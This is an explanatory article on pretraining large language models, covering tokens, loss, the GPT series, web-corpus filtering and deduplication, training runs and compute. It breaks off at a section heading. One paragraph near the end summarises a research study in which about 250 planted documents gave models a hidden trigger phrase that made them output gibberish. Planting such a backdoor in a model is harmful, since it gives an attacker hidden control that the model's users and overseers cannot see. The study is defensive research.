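# Pretraining on web-scale text and the early safety concerns about it inside AI labs

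## What pretraining is

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model, and usually the stage that takes the most computing power. A neural network processes a very large collection of text, most of it from the web, and learns to predict what comes next from the text so far. Later stages turn the pretrained network into a coding tool or a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or one of its competitors.

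### Tokens, parameters and prediction

Before the network processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often, so a common word becomes a single token while a rare one stays in several pieces. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Radford, Wu and colleagues in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They built the vocabulary from single bytes, so it covers any string of characters, including a misspelled name or a line of code.

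A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the network's first predictions are worthless. Training repeats one step an enormous number of times. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. A program then compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Whatever the network learns about language or the world is stored in its parameters.

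Pretraining needs no human labels because the right answer is the next token, which is already in the text. An article of a thousand tokens supplies about a thousand exercises. With older methods, teaching a program to tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones required someone to mark thousands of reviews by hand, and the next task required a new set. When OpenAI announced its first GPT model in June 2018, it said the method was attractive because it didn't need hand-labelled data. Training could therefore grow along with computing power and the supply of raw text.

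### Measuring prediction: loss and perplexity

A model's prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. The score for that prediction depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × [ ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) ]

where p(t₂ | t₁) means the probability of the second token given the first, and ln is the natural logarithm. The full name is cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would incur no penalty at that position; the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the GPT-1 paper, wrote the goal as making the sum of the logarithms as large as possible, which comes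 to the same thing with the sign reversed.

Take the sentence "The cat sat down", count each word as one token, and suppose a model gave these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Text before it | Probability given | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | none | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| cat | The | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| sat | The cat | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| down | The cat sat | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The last column adds up to 6.908, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.727. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is e^1.727, or about 5.6. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. If further training raised the probability of "sat" from 0.40 to 0.80 and changed nothing else, the loss would fall to 1.554 and the perplexity to 4.7.

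No model will reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because more than one next word is often possible. After "The cat sat", a writer may continue with "down", "on" or "there", and no amount of training changes that. Nobody knows exactly how low the loss can go.

Losses are also comparable only when the models predict the same text, split into tokens the same way. GPT-1 reached a perplexity of 18.4 on a collection of books, which is a loss of about 2.9. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he calls loss log-perplexity. He put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8, or a perplexity of roughly 2.2. He measured these on OpenAI's own code, which is far more predictable than fiction. We can therefore compare his figures with one another to judge progress, but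 not with GPT-1's.

The network that makes the predictions is nearly always a transformer, a design introduced in 2017. It takes in a sequence of tokens, up to a maximum length called the context window, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write text, software picks one of these tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. Transformers are better than earlier designs at using words that appeared hundreds of tokens back. The context window was 512 tokens in GPT-1, 1,024 in GPT-2 and 2,048 in GPT-3.

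### The base model and what post-training adds

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not necessarily answer the prompt. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a well-known example. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 produced more prompts, to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. This is a poor answer but a reasonable prediction, because such a line on a web page could well belong to a list of exercises.

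OpenAI gave the same prompt to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that had gone through post-training. Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth for everyone to see. The full reply is in a dataset on Hugging Face.

GPT-3 and InstructGPT share an architecture. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write good responses and to rank several of the model's outputs, then trained GPT-3 further on both. Training on the rankings, which serve as a reward signal, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The same people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make a system behave as its developers and users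 intend. He told Axios, for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), that predicting the next word is very different from safely doing the task a user wants done.

A common reading of results like these, that pretraining creates abilities and post-training brings them out, is a simplification. Pachocki shares that reading and calls the later stages "targeted elicitation", but his own essay shows that training a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers (chain-of-thought reasoning) sharply improves its abilities without improving its loss on ordinary text.

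### Why prediction can require knowledge

Predicting the next word can require grammar, factual knowledge or arithmetic. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", so a good predictor has to track the subject of the sentence past a nearer noun. After "The capital of Australia is", it needs a fact. After "Anna had seven apples, gave away two and ate one, which left her with", it needs to subtract. Handling such cases lowers a model's loss, so training favours parameter settings that handle them. Training also favours memorised phrases and crude shortcuts where those work, and an observer cannot tell from the loss alone whether a model is relying on them.

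Radford, Wu and colleagues made the argument more general. People describe tasks in words, and web text contains many examples of tasks done in passing. In their training text, some writers quoted a French phrase and then gave the English, and one remarked that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum". A model has to translate to predict the second half of such a sentence. Similarly, when a text contains a question followed by its answer, a model that predicts the text perfectly also answers the question perfectly, because the answer is part of the text. They knew that real models fall short of perfect prediction. They called it "speculation" that a large enough model would begin to pick up tasks this way, and they ran tests to find out.

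In one test, LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage that people can complete only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 raised the best accuracy for a language model from 19% to about 53%, and to 63% with a filter that ruled out some unsuitable words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 reached 76%, and 86% when the prompt included a few solved examples. GPT-3 also answered 64% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly, with no examples or reference material. Scores on TriviaQA rose smoothly with model size, which suggests that bigger networks store more facts.

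A web-scale corpus may contain the test questions, so a high score could reflect memorization. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They later found that the overlaps had little effect on most scores. The models' abilities were also uneven. GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and GPT-3 still did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

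### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI's first three GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) models show most clearly what happened when a lab kept the same method and enlarged everything else.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Over 7,000 unpublished books, about 5 GB |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages, 40 GB |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, 60% of them from filtered web text that came to 570 GB |

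Pretraining GPT-1 took a month on eight graphics processors. The model still needed separate training on labelled examples for each task, after which it beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 benchmarks. OpenAI noted in its announcement that the hardware and dataset were modest, and concluded that there was a lot of room for improvement.

GPT-2 had about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1, and OpenAI tested it on tasks without further training. It scored well below specialised systems in translation and question answering, but OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described prose samples that stayed coherent for a page or more. The company at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse.

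GPT-3 had almost 120 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but nearly the same design. It could pick up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. This worked for three-digit arithmetic and for using an invented word correctly after a single definition. Larger models often benefited more from the examples. Loss also kept falling along the same smooth curve as in earlier, smaller models, a regularity that researchers describe with scaling laws. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a discussion among researchers, reports that participants found it remarkable for such abilities to come merely from a larger model and more data. Several of them expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

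### Pretraining in 2026

Pretraining seemed to lose its central place for a while. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reported in the news site Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The article gave mostly economic reasons: chips were scarce, and training models to reason after pretraining produced similar gains at much lower cost. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary because spending on post-training was growing too fast for it to stay cheap for long.

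The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 fit that account fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads them as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a steep improvement starting with GPT-5.3. If so, most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training, and pretraining has since become a main source of gains again. This reading is uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

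Developers in 2026 still begin by pretraining a base model and then put a large and growing effort into post-training. Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year before it moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76, and that important results then began to come one after another. Mowshowitz accepts this account but doubts that it proves the lower loss caused the results, since so much else was improving at the same time.

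Pachocki expects further abilities of this order at losses of around 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2019. Its researchers thought that more compute and data would raise GPT-2's scores on the tasks they were already testing, but they had much less evidence about tasks nobody had thought to test. The lab meant to keep building larger models, and it could not tell from falling loss which abilities greater scale would bring.

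## How web pages become a training corpus

Larger models need more text, and OpenAI changed how it gathered text with each new GPT. For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted web pages that a person had found worth reading, but they could not pay people to check millions of pages, so they relied on Reddit users' choices. Their corpus, WebText, consisted of outside pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three from other users' votes.

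OpenAI's researchers considered using Common Crawl for GPT-2 but rejected it because much of its text was unintelligible. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages in each round and publishes the copies for anyone to download. GPT-3 needed more text than WebText, GPT-2's collection of pages linked from Reddit, could supply, so Brown, Mann and colleagues built most of its corpus from 41 Common Crawl snapshots. They trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled WebText and other hand-picked sources, and filtering kept little more than 1% of the original 45 terabytes of compressed text. They also chose how often to use each source in training. The filtered Common Crawl text held over 80% of the tokens they had collected, but GPT-3 was trained on less than half of it, while Wikipedia was repeated more than three times.

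Developers in 2026 follow the same outline with many more steps. Few of the companies with the strongest models publish the details, and the K2 team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence complains in *K2-V2* (2025) that frontier models have become black boxes in this respect. One of the fullest public accounts comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how they built a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and they released the training data and the processing code as well. Their web text shrank as follows:

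| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Extract text from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Apply rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| Remove exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| Remove near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| Cut repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Select by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty reached the model.

### Extraction and rules

Suppose a plumber has a web page on how to bleed a radiator. Common Crawl's copy is HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page, and the plumber's four paragraphs are mixed in with a menu, a cookie notice, advertising scripts and links. An extraction program has to find the paragraphs and drop the rest. Ettinger and colleagues used an open-source one, Resiliparse, on 104 Common Crawl snapshots from mid-2013 to late 2024.

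Text extraction damages formulas and program code most because their meaning depends on layout. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, the company behind a model called Beam, wrote its own extractor because it found that open-source ones often corrupted or dropped both.

The next filters are rules that a program can apply cheaply to billions of documents. For Olmo 3, a blocklist of spam and adult addresses removed about 1% of the pool. Limits on length removed 40%, limits on symbols 22%, and a check for repeated text 12.5%. Other rules deleted single lines such as "items in cart". This step, including a language classifier that kept only English, cost about $11,300 in rented computing.

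The language classifier removed only 2.4% of the pool, presumably because earlier rules had already discarded most pages in other languages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied an English filter alone to a sample of raw Common Crawl, and it kept only 28% of the text.

Rules of this kind also remove good technical writing, because a page full of equations has few letters and many symbols, as garbage text often does. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report this problem with an English corpus they built for Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The standard thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents. They dropped five rules, loosened three, and exempted pages on mathematics, science and programming from all of them, which left 34.2 billion. They then used a model to score each page for writing, coherence,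 completeness and safety, which reduced the total to 23.2 billion.

Reflection reached a similar conclusion. Before filtering anything, it sorted its pages into mathematics, code, science, other English text and other languages. It then designed different rules for each group except the other languages, which it handled separately. In a test, the standard rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the technical web text Reflection had chosen for training, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. Because Reflection's own pipeline had already approved that text, the test measures how far the two methods disagree. How much useful text the standard rules discard depends on whether Reflection chose well.

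### Finding duplicates

The plumber's page may appear in the pool dozens of times, because Common Crawl visited it in different years and other sites copied it. Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a number, called a fingerprint, from each document's text. Identical texts get the same fingerprint and different texts almost certainly don't, so the program keeps one document per fingerprint. This step removed two thirds of Olmo 3's remaining documents.

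A copy with a new footer has a different fingerprint. To catch it, most developers use a method called MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap. Take these two sentences:

- A: bleed the radiator when the top feels cold
- B: bleed the radiator when the top feels cool

Each sentence contains six overlapping runs of three words. The two sentences share five of these runs and have seven distinct runs between them. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs, or 5/7, about 0.71.

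Full lists of runs take up too much space to compare across billions of documents, so MinHash replaces each list with a few numbers. A hash function turns any run of words into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. For each document, the program keeps only the smallest number, then repeats the process with other hash functions. With three functions and invented values:

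| Run of words | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bleed the radiator | A and B | 62 | 17 | 45 |
| the radiator when | A and B | 31 | 88 | 70 |
| radiator when the | A and B | 90 | 54 | 23 |
| when the top | A and B | 14 | 73 | 81 |
| the top feels | A and B | 57 | 29 | 66 |
| top feels cold | A | 48 | 95 | 9 |
| top feels cool | B | 76 | 41 | 38 |
| **Smallest in A** | | 14 | 17 | 9 |
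| **Smallest in B** | | 14 | 17 | 23 |

The smallest numbers agree for two of the three functions, which gives an estimate of 0.67. The method works because each of the seven runs is equally likely to receive the smallest number. A and B have the same minimum whenever that number falls on one of the five runs they share, which has a probability of 5/7.

Ettinger and colleagues used runs of five tokens and 286 hash values per document, arranged in 26 groups of 11. Two documents became candidates if all 11 values matched in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the probability of this is

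1 − (1 − s¹¹)²⁶

which comes to about 90% at a similarity of 0.8 and about 1% at 0.5. The groups also save an enormous amount of work. Documents with the same 11 values land in the same bucket, so the program never has to compare every document with every other. A second pass then checked the candidates' similarity more closely and kept the most recent version of each page. Finally, the developers looked for passages of at least 500 bytes that occurred more than once, such as standard headers and footers, and cut 14% of the remaining text.

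Some redundant pages share few exact phrases. Li and colleagues found groups of up to hundreds of thousands of pages that filled in the same template, such as salary calculators for each US state. They detected these groups by using a model to turn each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then comparing the lists. Removing the matches reduced the corpus from 8.0 billion documents to 6.4 billion, and test models trained without this step scored lower. But when GPT-4o judged the matches, a simple cut-off had a false-positive rate of 37.5% even among the closest ones. A voting scheme that required several matches before deleting a page lowered this to 28%.

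Deduplication also discards some information about quality, since pages with many copies tend to be better than average. The K2 team removed duplicates and then repeated good pages, judging quality partly by how many years a page had stayed online.

### Choosing the better pages

Some worthless pages pass every rule, so Ettinger and colleagues trained a quality classifier, a small program that scores documents by the words in them. They gave it conversations with chatbots, sets of instructions with answers, and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms as good examples, and ordinary web text as bad examples. "Quality" here means resemblance to a helpful answer, so the plumber's page would probably score well, while a fine short story might not.

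A second classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics. Within each topic, the developers ranked documents by quality, discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the better ones, with the top 5% appearing up to seven times. In tests on models with 1 billion parameters, this schedule beat every simple cut-off they tried.

Li and colleagues compared their corpus, CuraWeb, with Olmo 3's by training identical models of 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each. The CuraWeb model averaged 48.1% across ten benchmarks, and the Olmo 3 corpus model averaged 45.3%. DCLM, an older open corpus whose methods Olmo 3 largely follows, scored 46.3%. CuraWeb's largest gains were on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, while DCLM did slightly better on two tests of common sense. CuraWeb's final selection favours pages with high scores for knowledge and educational value, which probably helps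 with exams. The advantage over DCLM remained at 1 trillion tokens, but the models were small, and nobody outside Meituan appears to have repeated the comparison.

### Adding code, papers and books

Web text is only part of the mix, and its share has fallen in some recent models:

| Source | GPT-3 (2020) | Olmo 3 (2025) | Beam (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 82% | 76% | 40% |
| Code | not listed | 7% | 35% |
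| Science and mathematics | not listed | 17% | 24% |
| Books | 16% | not listed | not listed |
| Encyclopedias and other | 3% | under 0.1% | under 1% |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 5.9 trillion | 23.8 trillion |

The categories overlap, because Reflection counts web pages about programming as code and GPT-3's web text contained some code. But the shift towards technical material is large, and it fits Reflection's aim of building a model for coding and reasoning.

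To choose the proportions of Olmo 3's training data, the developers trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixes. They fitted a formula that predicted test performance from the mix, then searched for the mix with the best predicted performance. The web text in that mix had a much larger share of science and software than the web does. Performance improved on average but fell on 13 of 54 tasks.

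Academic papers need their own pipeline because most are PDFs. The Olmo 3 team's crawler collected 238 million PDFs, following site owners' instructions to crawlers and not bypassing paywalls, and 108 million remained after filtering. One filter checked for private information. It had to account for whether the author meant the document to be public, because a name and an employer are normal in a conference paper but sensitive in a bank statement. The company Reflection transcribed its PDFs with an image-reading model, which sometimes invented text or repeated itself on blank or faded pages, so the company trained detectors to remove these errors.

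The sharpest copyright disputes are over books. Anthropic bought and scanned printed books, but it also downloaded millions of pirated copies. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement ended the case before a higher court could rule on whether training itself infringes copyright.

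The last step is to turn the chosen text into training batches. Reflection joined its documents end to end, with a marker after each, and cut the result into sequences of 16,384 tokens. If the plumber's page is 600 tokens long, it might share a sequence with two dozen unrelated pages. A mask prevents the model from using one page to predict the text of another. Long documents caused problems when their pieces landed in neighbouring batches, so Reflection cut them at random points and scattered the pieces. Olmo 3's larger model processed 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens, at each training step.

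### When filtering stops helping

All this work assumes that a model learns more from good text than from everything available. Mohri and colleagues tested this by giving models far more training than usual on a small amount of text. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of raw Common Crawl containing 670 million to 10 billion tokens. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They measured loss on three cleaner collections of text, which should have favoured the filtered versions.

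Raw text produced the worst models when training was short. With longer training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on raw text than on any filtered version, and larger models reached this point sooner. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, there was no sign that training on raw text would ever match training on filtered text, except with the strictest filter. Mohri and colleagues suggest that only large models have enough capacity to keep junk separate from useful text.

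Researchers then deliberately added junk to the training data. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models, and extra web pages with the words in scrambled order even helped them. A scrambled page about France still has "France" near "Paris". The benefit disappeared at the start of a document, where a model cannot yet detect whether the words are in order.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, so models trained on the same tokens many times, while models trained on the raw text still had new text to learn from. The result therefore depends on how much text is left after filtering as much as on its quality. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the raw text overtook text from a standard filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample.

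Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from these crossing points to estimate that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text on a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl at about 10³⁰ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They estimate that the largest recent pretraining runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030, still a tenth of the compute needed. The extrapolation covers a huge range, and they did not test synthetic text or the sparse architecture used by models such as Beam, in which only part of the network processes each token.

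Reflection's experiments at a more practical scale support the same conclusion. It divided its English web text into 20 quality tiers and found that its smallest test models did best when trained on the top three, while the largest did best on the top six. It kept nine tiers for Beam. Looser filters seem to suit larger runs, but Reflection still discarded most of the web text it started with, which looks sensible at present levels of compute.

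### How much text is left

Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the public internet contains 200 to 500 trillion tokens of text. The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who expected training corpora to grow as large as the entire stock of usable text between 2026 and 2032.

Developers run short of good text much sooner. Olmo 3's pipeline got 8.1 trillion tokens from 252.6 billion documents, before the final selection by quality. Reflection started with 245 billion pages and had 9.7 trillion tokens after filtering, not counting text in other languages. Adding that text, code and papers brought the supply of distinct tokens to 13.7 trillion. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which required repeating some of the text.

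Mohri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the benefit of repeating training data falls off after about four passes. Beam was trained on its text 1.7 times on average and its code 2.3 times. Olmo 3 repeated its collection of mathematical web pages, which are scarce, between four and five times. Both projects could have repeated their data somewhat more, but repetition would not meet the needs of a model that required 100 trillion tokens of similar quality.

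Developers also use models to write new text. The K2 team had a small model turn web documents into questions and answers, and added about 950 billion words of this text to its pretraining corpus. Others save synthetic text for midtraining, a shorter stage late in a base model's training. JD.com, the Chinese retailer behind *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), raised the synthetic share of its data to over 60% in this stage. Synthetic text also made up over half of Olmo 3's midtraining data.

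Ettinger and colleagues took 7,500 practice problems from a mathematics benchmark and had a model write 100 similar problems for each, with solutions. A short training run on a mix of these and web text raised the benchmark score by 13 points. Such gains make synthetic text attractive, but the scores can mislead because the new problems closely resembled the test. The developers kept this kind of material out of the main pretraining stage partly because it affected test results so strongly that they could no longer judge their other sources. They also tried five kinds of synthetic text from an existing collection and found that four were worse than natural web pages.

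### What nobody checks

Reading Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents at one a minute, day and night, would take a person about 6,000 years. Developers therefore use samples, statistics and classifiers to learn what their corpora contain. Critics of large language models have objected to training on text that nobody has properly documented.

The classifiers make many mistakes. Olmo 3's topic classifier found only 57.5% of the adult pages in a test of 20,000 documents. Reflection tested two popular quality classifiers, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of documents that its staff had chosen to be tricky, and measured how often each ranked a good document above a bad one. Guessing would score 50%. DCLM scored 65% and FineWeb-Edu 52%, while Reflection's own classifier scored 91%. On a sample of ordinary web pages, DCLM scored 60% and FineWeb-Edu 66%. Reflection's own model had labeled that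 sample, which gave its classifier an advantage, but the other two classifiers' poor scores on the hand-picked set are harder to attribute to the labeling. Labs that try to remove dangerous material also depend on classifiers and face the same kind of error.

Ordinary falsehoods may do limited damage because true statements usually outnumber them. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents on a few exam subjects, such as astronomy and genetics, and asked a model whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting documents were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones. This was a brief check on topics with distinctive keywords, and the ratio could be quite different for disputed subjects.

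Someone can deliberately change a model's behaviour by planting a small number of documents in its pretraining data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to attack. The researchers chose a harmless behaviour and put the documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get them through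 the crawl and the filters, and nobody yet knows whether so few documents could teach a model something more dangerous.

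## The training run and how its results scale

Once the corpus is ready, developers train the model by repeating a short procedure, called a step, sometimes more than a million times. *K2-V2* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describe two recent runs in unusual detail, including what broke.

### One training step

Each training step uses a batch of text. For K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters, a batch was 1,200 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 9.8 million tokens. At every position, the network scores each token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and calculates the loss for the whole batch.

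The program then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The idea is easiest to see with the scores themselves. If a token has probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is p − 1 if the token really came next and p if it didn't. To lower the loss, the program moves each score a little in the opposite direction from its gradient. Suppose "The cat sat" has only three possible continuations, the text continues with "down", and the program moves each score by a tenth of its gradient:

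| Next token | Probability | Gradient | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down (correct) | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.519 |
| on | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.03 | 0.287 |
| there | 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.02 | 0.194 |

The loss at this position falls from 0.693 to 0.656.

Training can change the scores only by changing the parameters, because the scores are the network's output. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the gradients for the scores and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute a gradient for every parameter. The program averages these gradients over the batch and uses the averages to update the parameters. Most developers use some version of a method called Adam, which also tracks each parameter's recent gradients and takes smaller steps where they have been erratic.

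The learning rate is the fraction of the gradient used in each update (a tenth in the example). Developers usually raise it from near zero over the first few thousand steps, then lower it slowly for the rest of the run. The K2 team planned to lower it to zero, because a pilot model with 257 million parameters had done slightly better that way than with a rate that stopped at 10% of its peak. In the full run, the parameters almost stopped changing once the rate fell below 1% of its peak, possibly because the updates had become too small for the number format to record. The team held the rate at 1% of its peak from then on.

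### Spreading the work over thousands of chips

At two bytes each, K2-V2's parameters fill 140 gigabytes. The team's Nvidia H200 chips each have 141 gigabytes of memory, and training also needs room for gradients, Adam's records and intermediate results. The team therefore split the calculations in every layer among the eight chips of one server, a method called tensor parallelism. In a second method, data parallelism, each server held a complete copy of the model and processed three sequences per step, so a batch of 1,200 sequences implies 400 servers and 3,200 chips. The servers then averaged their gradients and all made the same update, which kept the copies identical.

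Developers can also put different layers on different chips and pass the text from one chip to the next. The chips holding later layers stand idle until the first sequences reach them. With only three sequences per copy of the model, the waste would have been large, so the K2 team didn't use this method. The team used a formula fitted to earlier experiments to get a batch size of 1,136 sequences, then rounded it up to 1,200 to suit the number of chips.

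Reflection's Beam has a sparse design called a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small subnetworks called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. The model has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. This greatly reduces calculation but creates a lot of traffic between chips, because neighbouring tokens go to different experts. Reflection kept that traffic inside racks of 72 chips with very fast connections. It also adjusted the router throughout the run to spread the tokens evenly, since the other experts have to wait for the busiest one. By the end, the busiest expert had only 4% more work than an equal share.

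Even after this tuning, Beam's 6,144 chips ran at about 21% of their theoretical peak speed, and some of the waste came from minor sources. One routine for rescaling numbers occupied so much of each chip that communication had to wait, and replacing it made every step 10% faster. Collecting statistics on the model's health added 15 seconds to any step on which Reflection did it, until a new system cut that to one second.

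### Hardware failures and loss spikes

Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days, and the job recovered from interruptions 103 times. That is one recovery every 4.7 hours, excluding 1.7 days when Reflection used the machines for something else. Several power failures took down the whole cluster. Network cards failed without producing an error message because of a bug in the communication software, so the job hung until a timer stopped it. A login credential also expired once during the run.

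When any chip in a training job fails, the whole job usually has to stop, because every copy of the model needs the averaged gradients before the next step. Reflection saved the complete state of the run, 7.7 terabytes, every 250 steps. After a failure, its software replaced the faulty machines, loaded the last saved state and repeated the lost steps. The median time from failure to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, and the chips then took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of full speed. Nineteen times, the job crashed again before it had fully recovered its speed.

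Reflection calculated that 77% of the run's total time went into steps that contributed to the final model. For the last fifth of the steps, it restarted the job with all the fixes collected by then, and the figure rose to 92%.

Even when the hardware works properly, training can suffer loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in loss. The K2 team saw most of its spikes in the first 40% of training. It attributes them partly to high learning rates and partly to the averages that Adam keeps, which can lag behind a rapid change. Narrow spikes usually corrected themselves within a few steps. Wide ones sometimes left the model worse at its tasks even after the loss fell again, so the team wrote a program to catch them. The program returned the run to the last saved state if the loss stayed above one threshold for a whole window of steps and also passed a second, higher threshold. It did this after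 a severe spike near step 464,000.

Failures like these make a run slower and more expensive but don't necessarily harm the model. Ettinger and colleagues report that base training of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, including crashes, mostly on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. They estimate that the finished reasoning model, including post-training, cost $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

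### Counting the compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a simple rule at OpenAI for the compute a run needs. With N parameters and D training tokens, the compute C in FLOP is

C ≈ 6ND

Most of a transformer's parameters are entries in large matrices. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running total. This takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Backpropagation takes twice as much computation because each parameter is used in two such calculations, one to compute its own gradient and one to pass the gradient back to the previous layer. The total is 6N FLOP per token.

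The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another across the context window, which was about 2% of the total for Beam. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

For a mixture of experts, N is the number of parameters used on each token. Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 11 times as much as GPT-3. Reflection's hardware figures give a similar total. Its chips each have a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and averaged 18% of that, including restarts. Over the 77% of 21.9 days that counted, 6,144 of them would have done about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

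Similar estimates show how fast the largest runs have grown. According to Transformer, 10²⁷ FLOP could train GPT-2 a million times, so GPT-2 took about 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but leaked data suggest that it used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a third of their peak speed, the chips would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate cited earlier for the largest recent runs, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute. Over the five or six years between them, compute grew by a factor of about 3.5 to 4.5 a year.

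### The power laws of 2020

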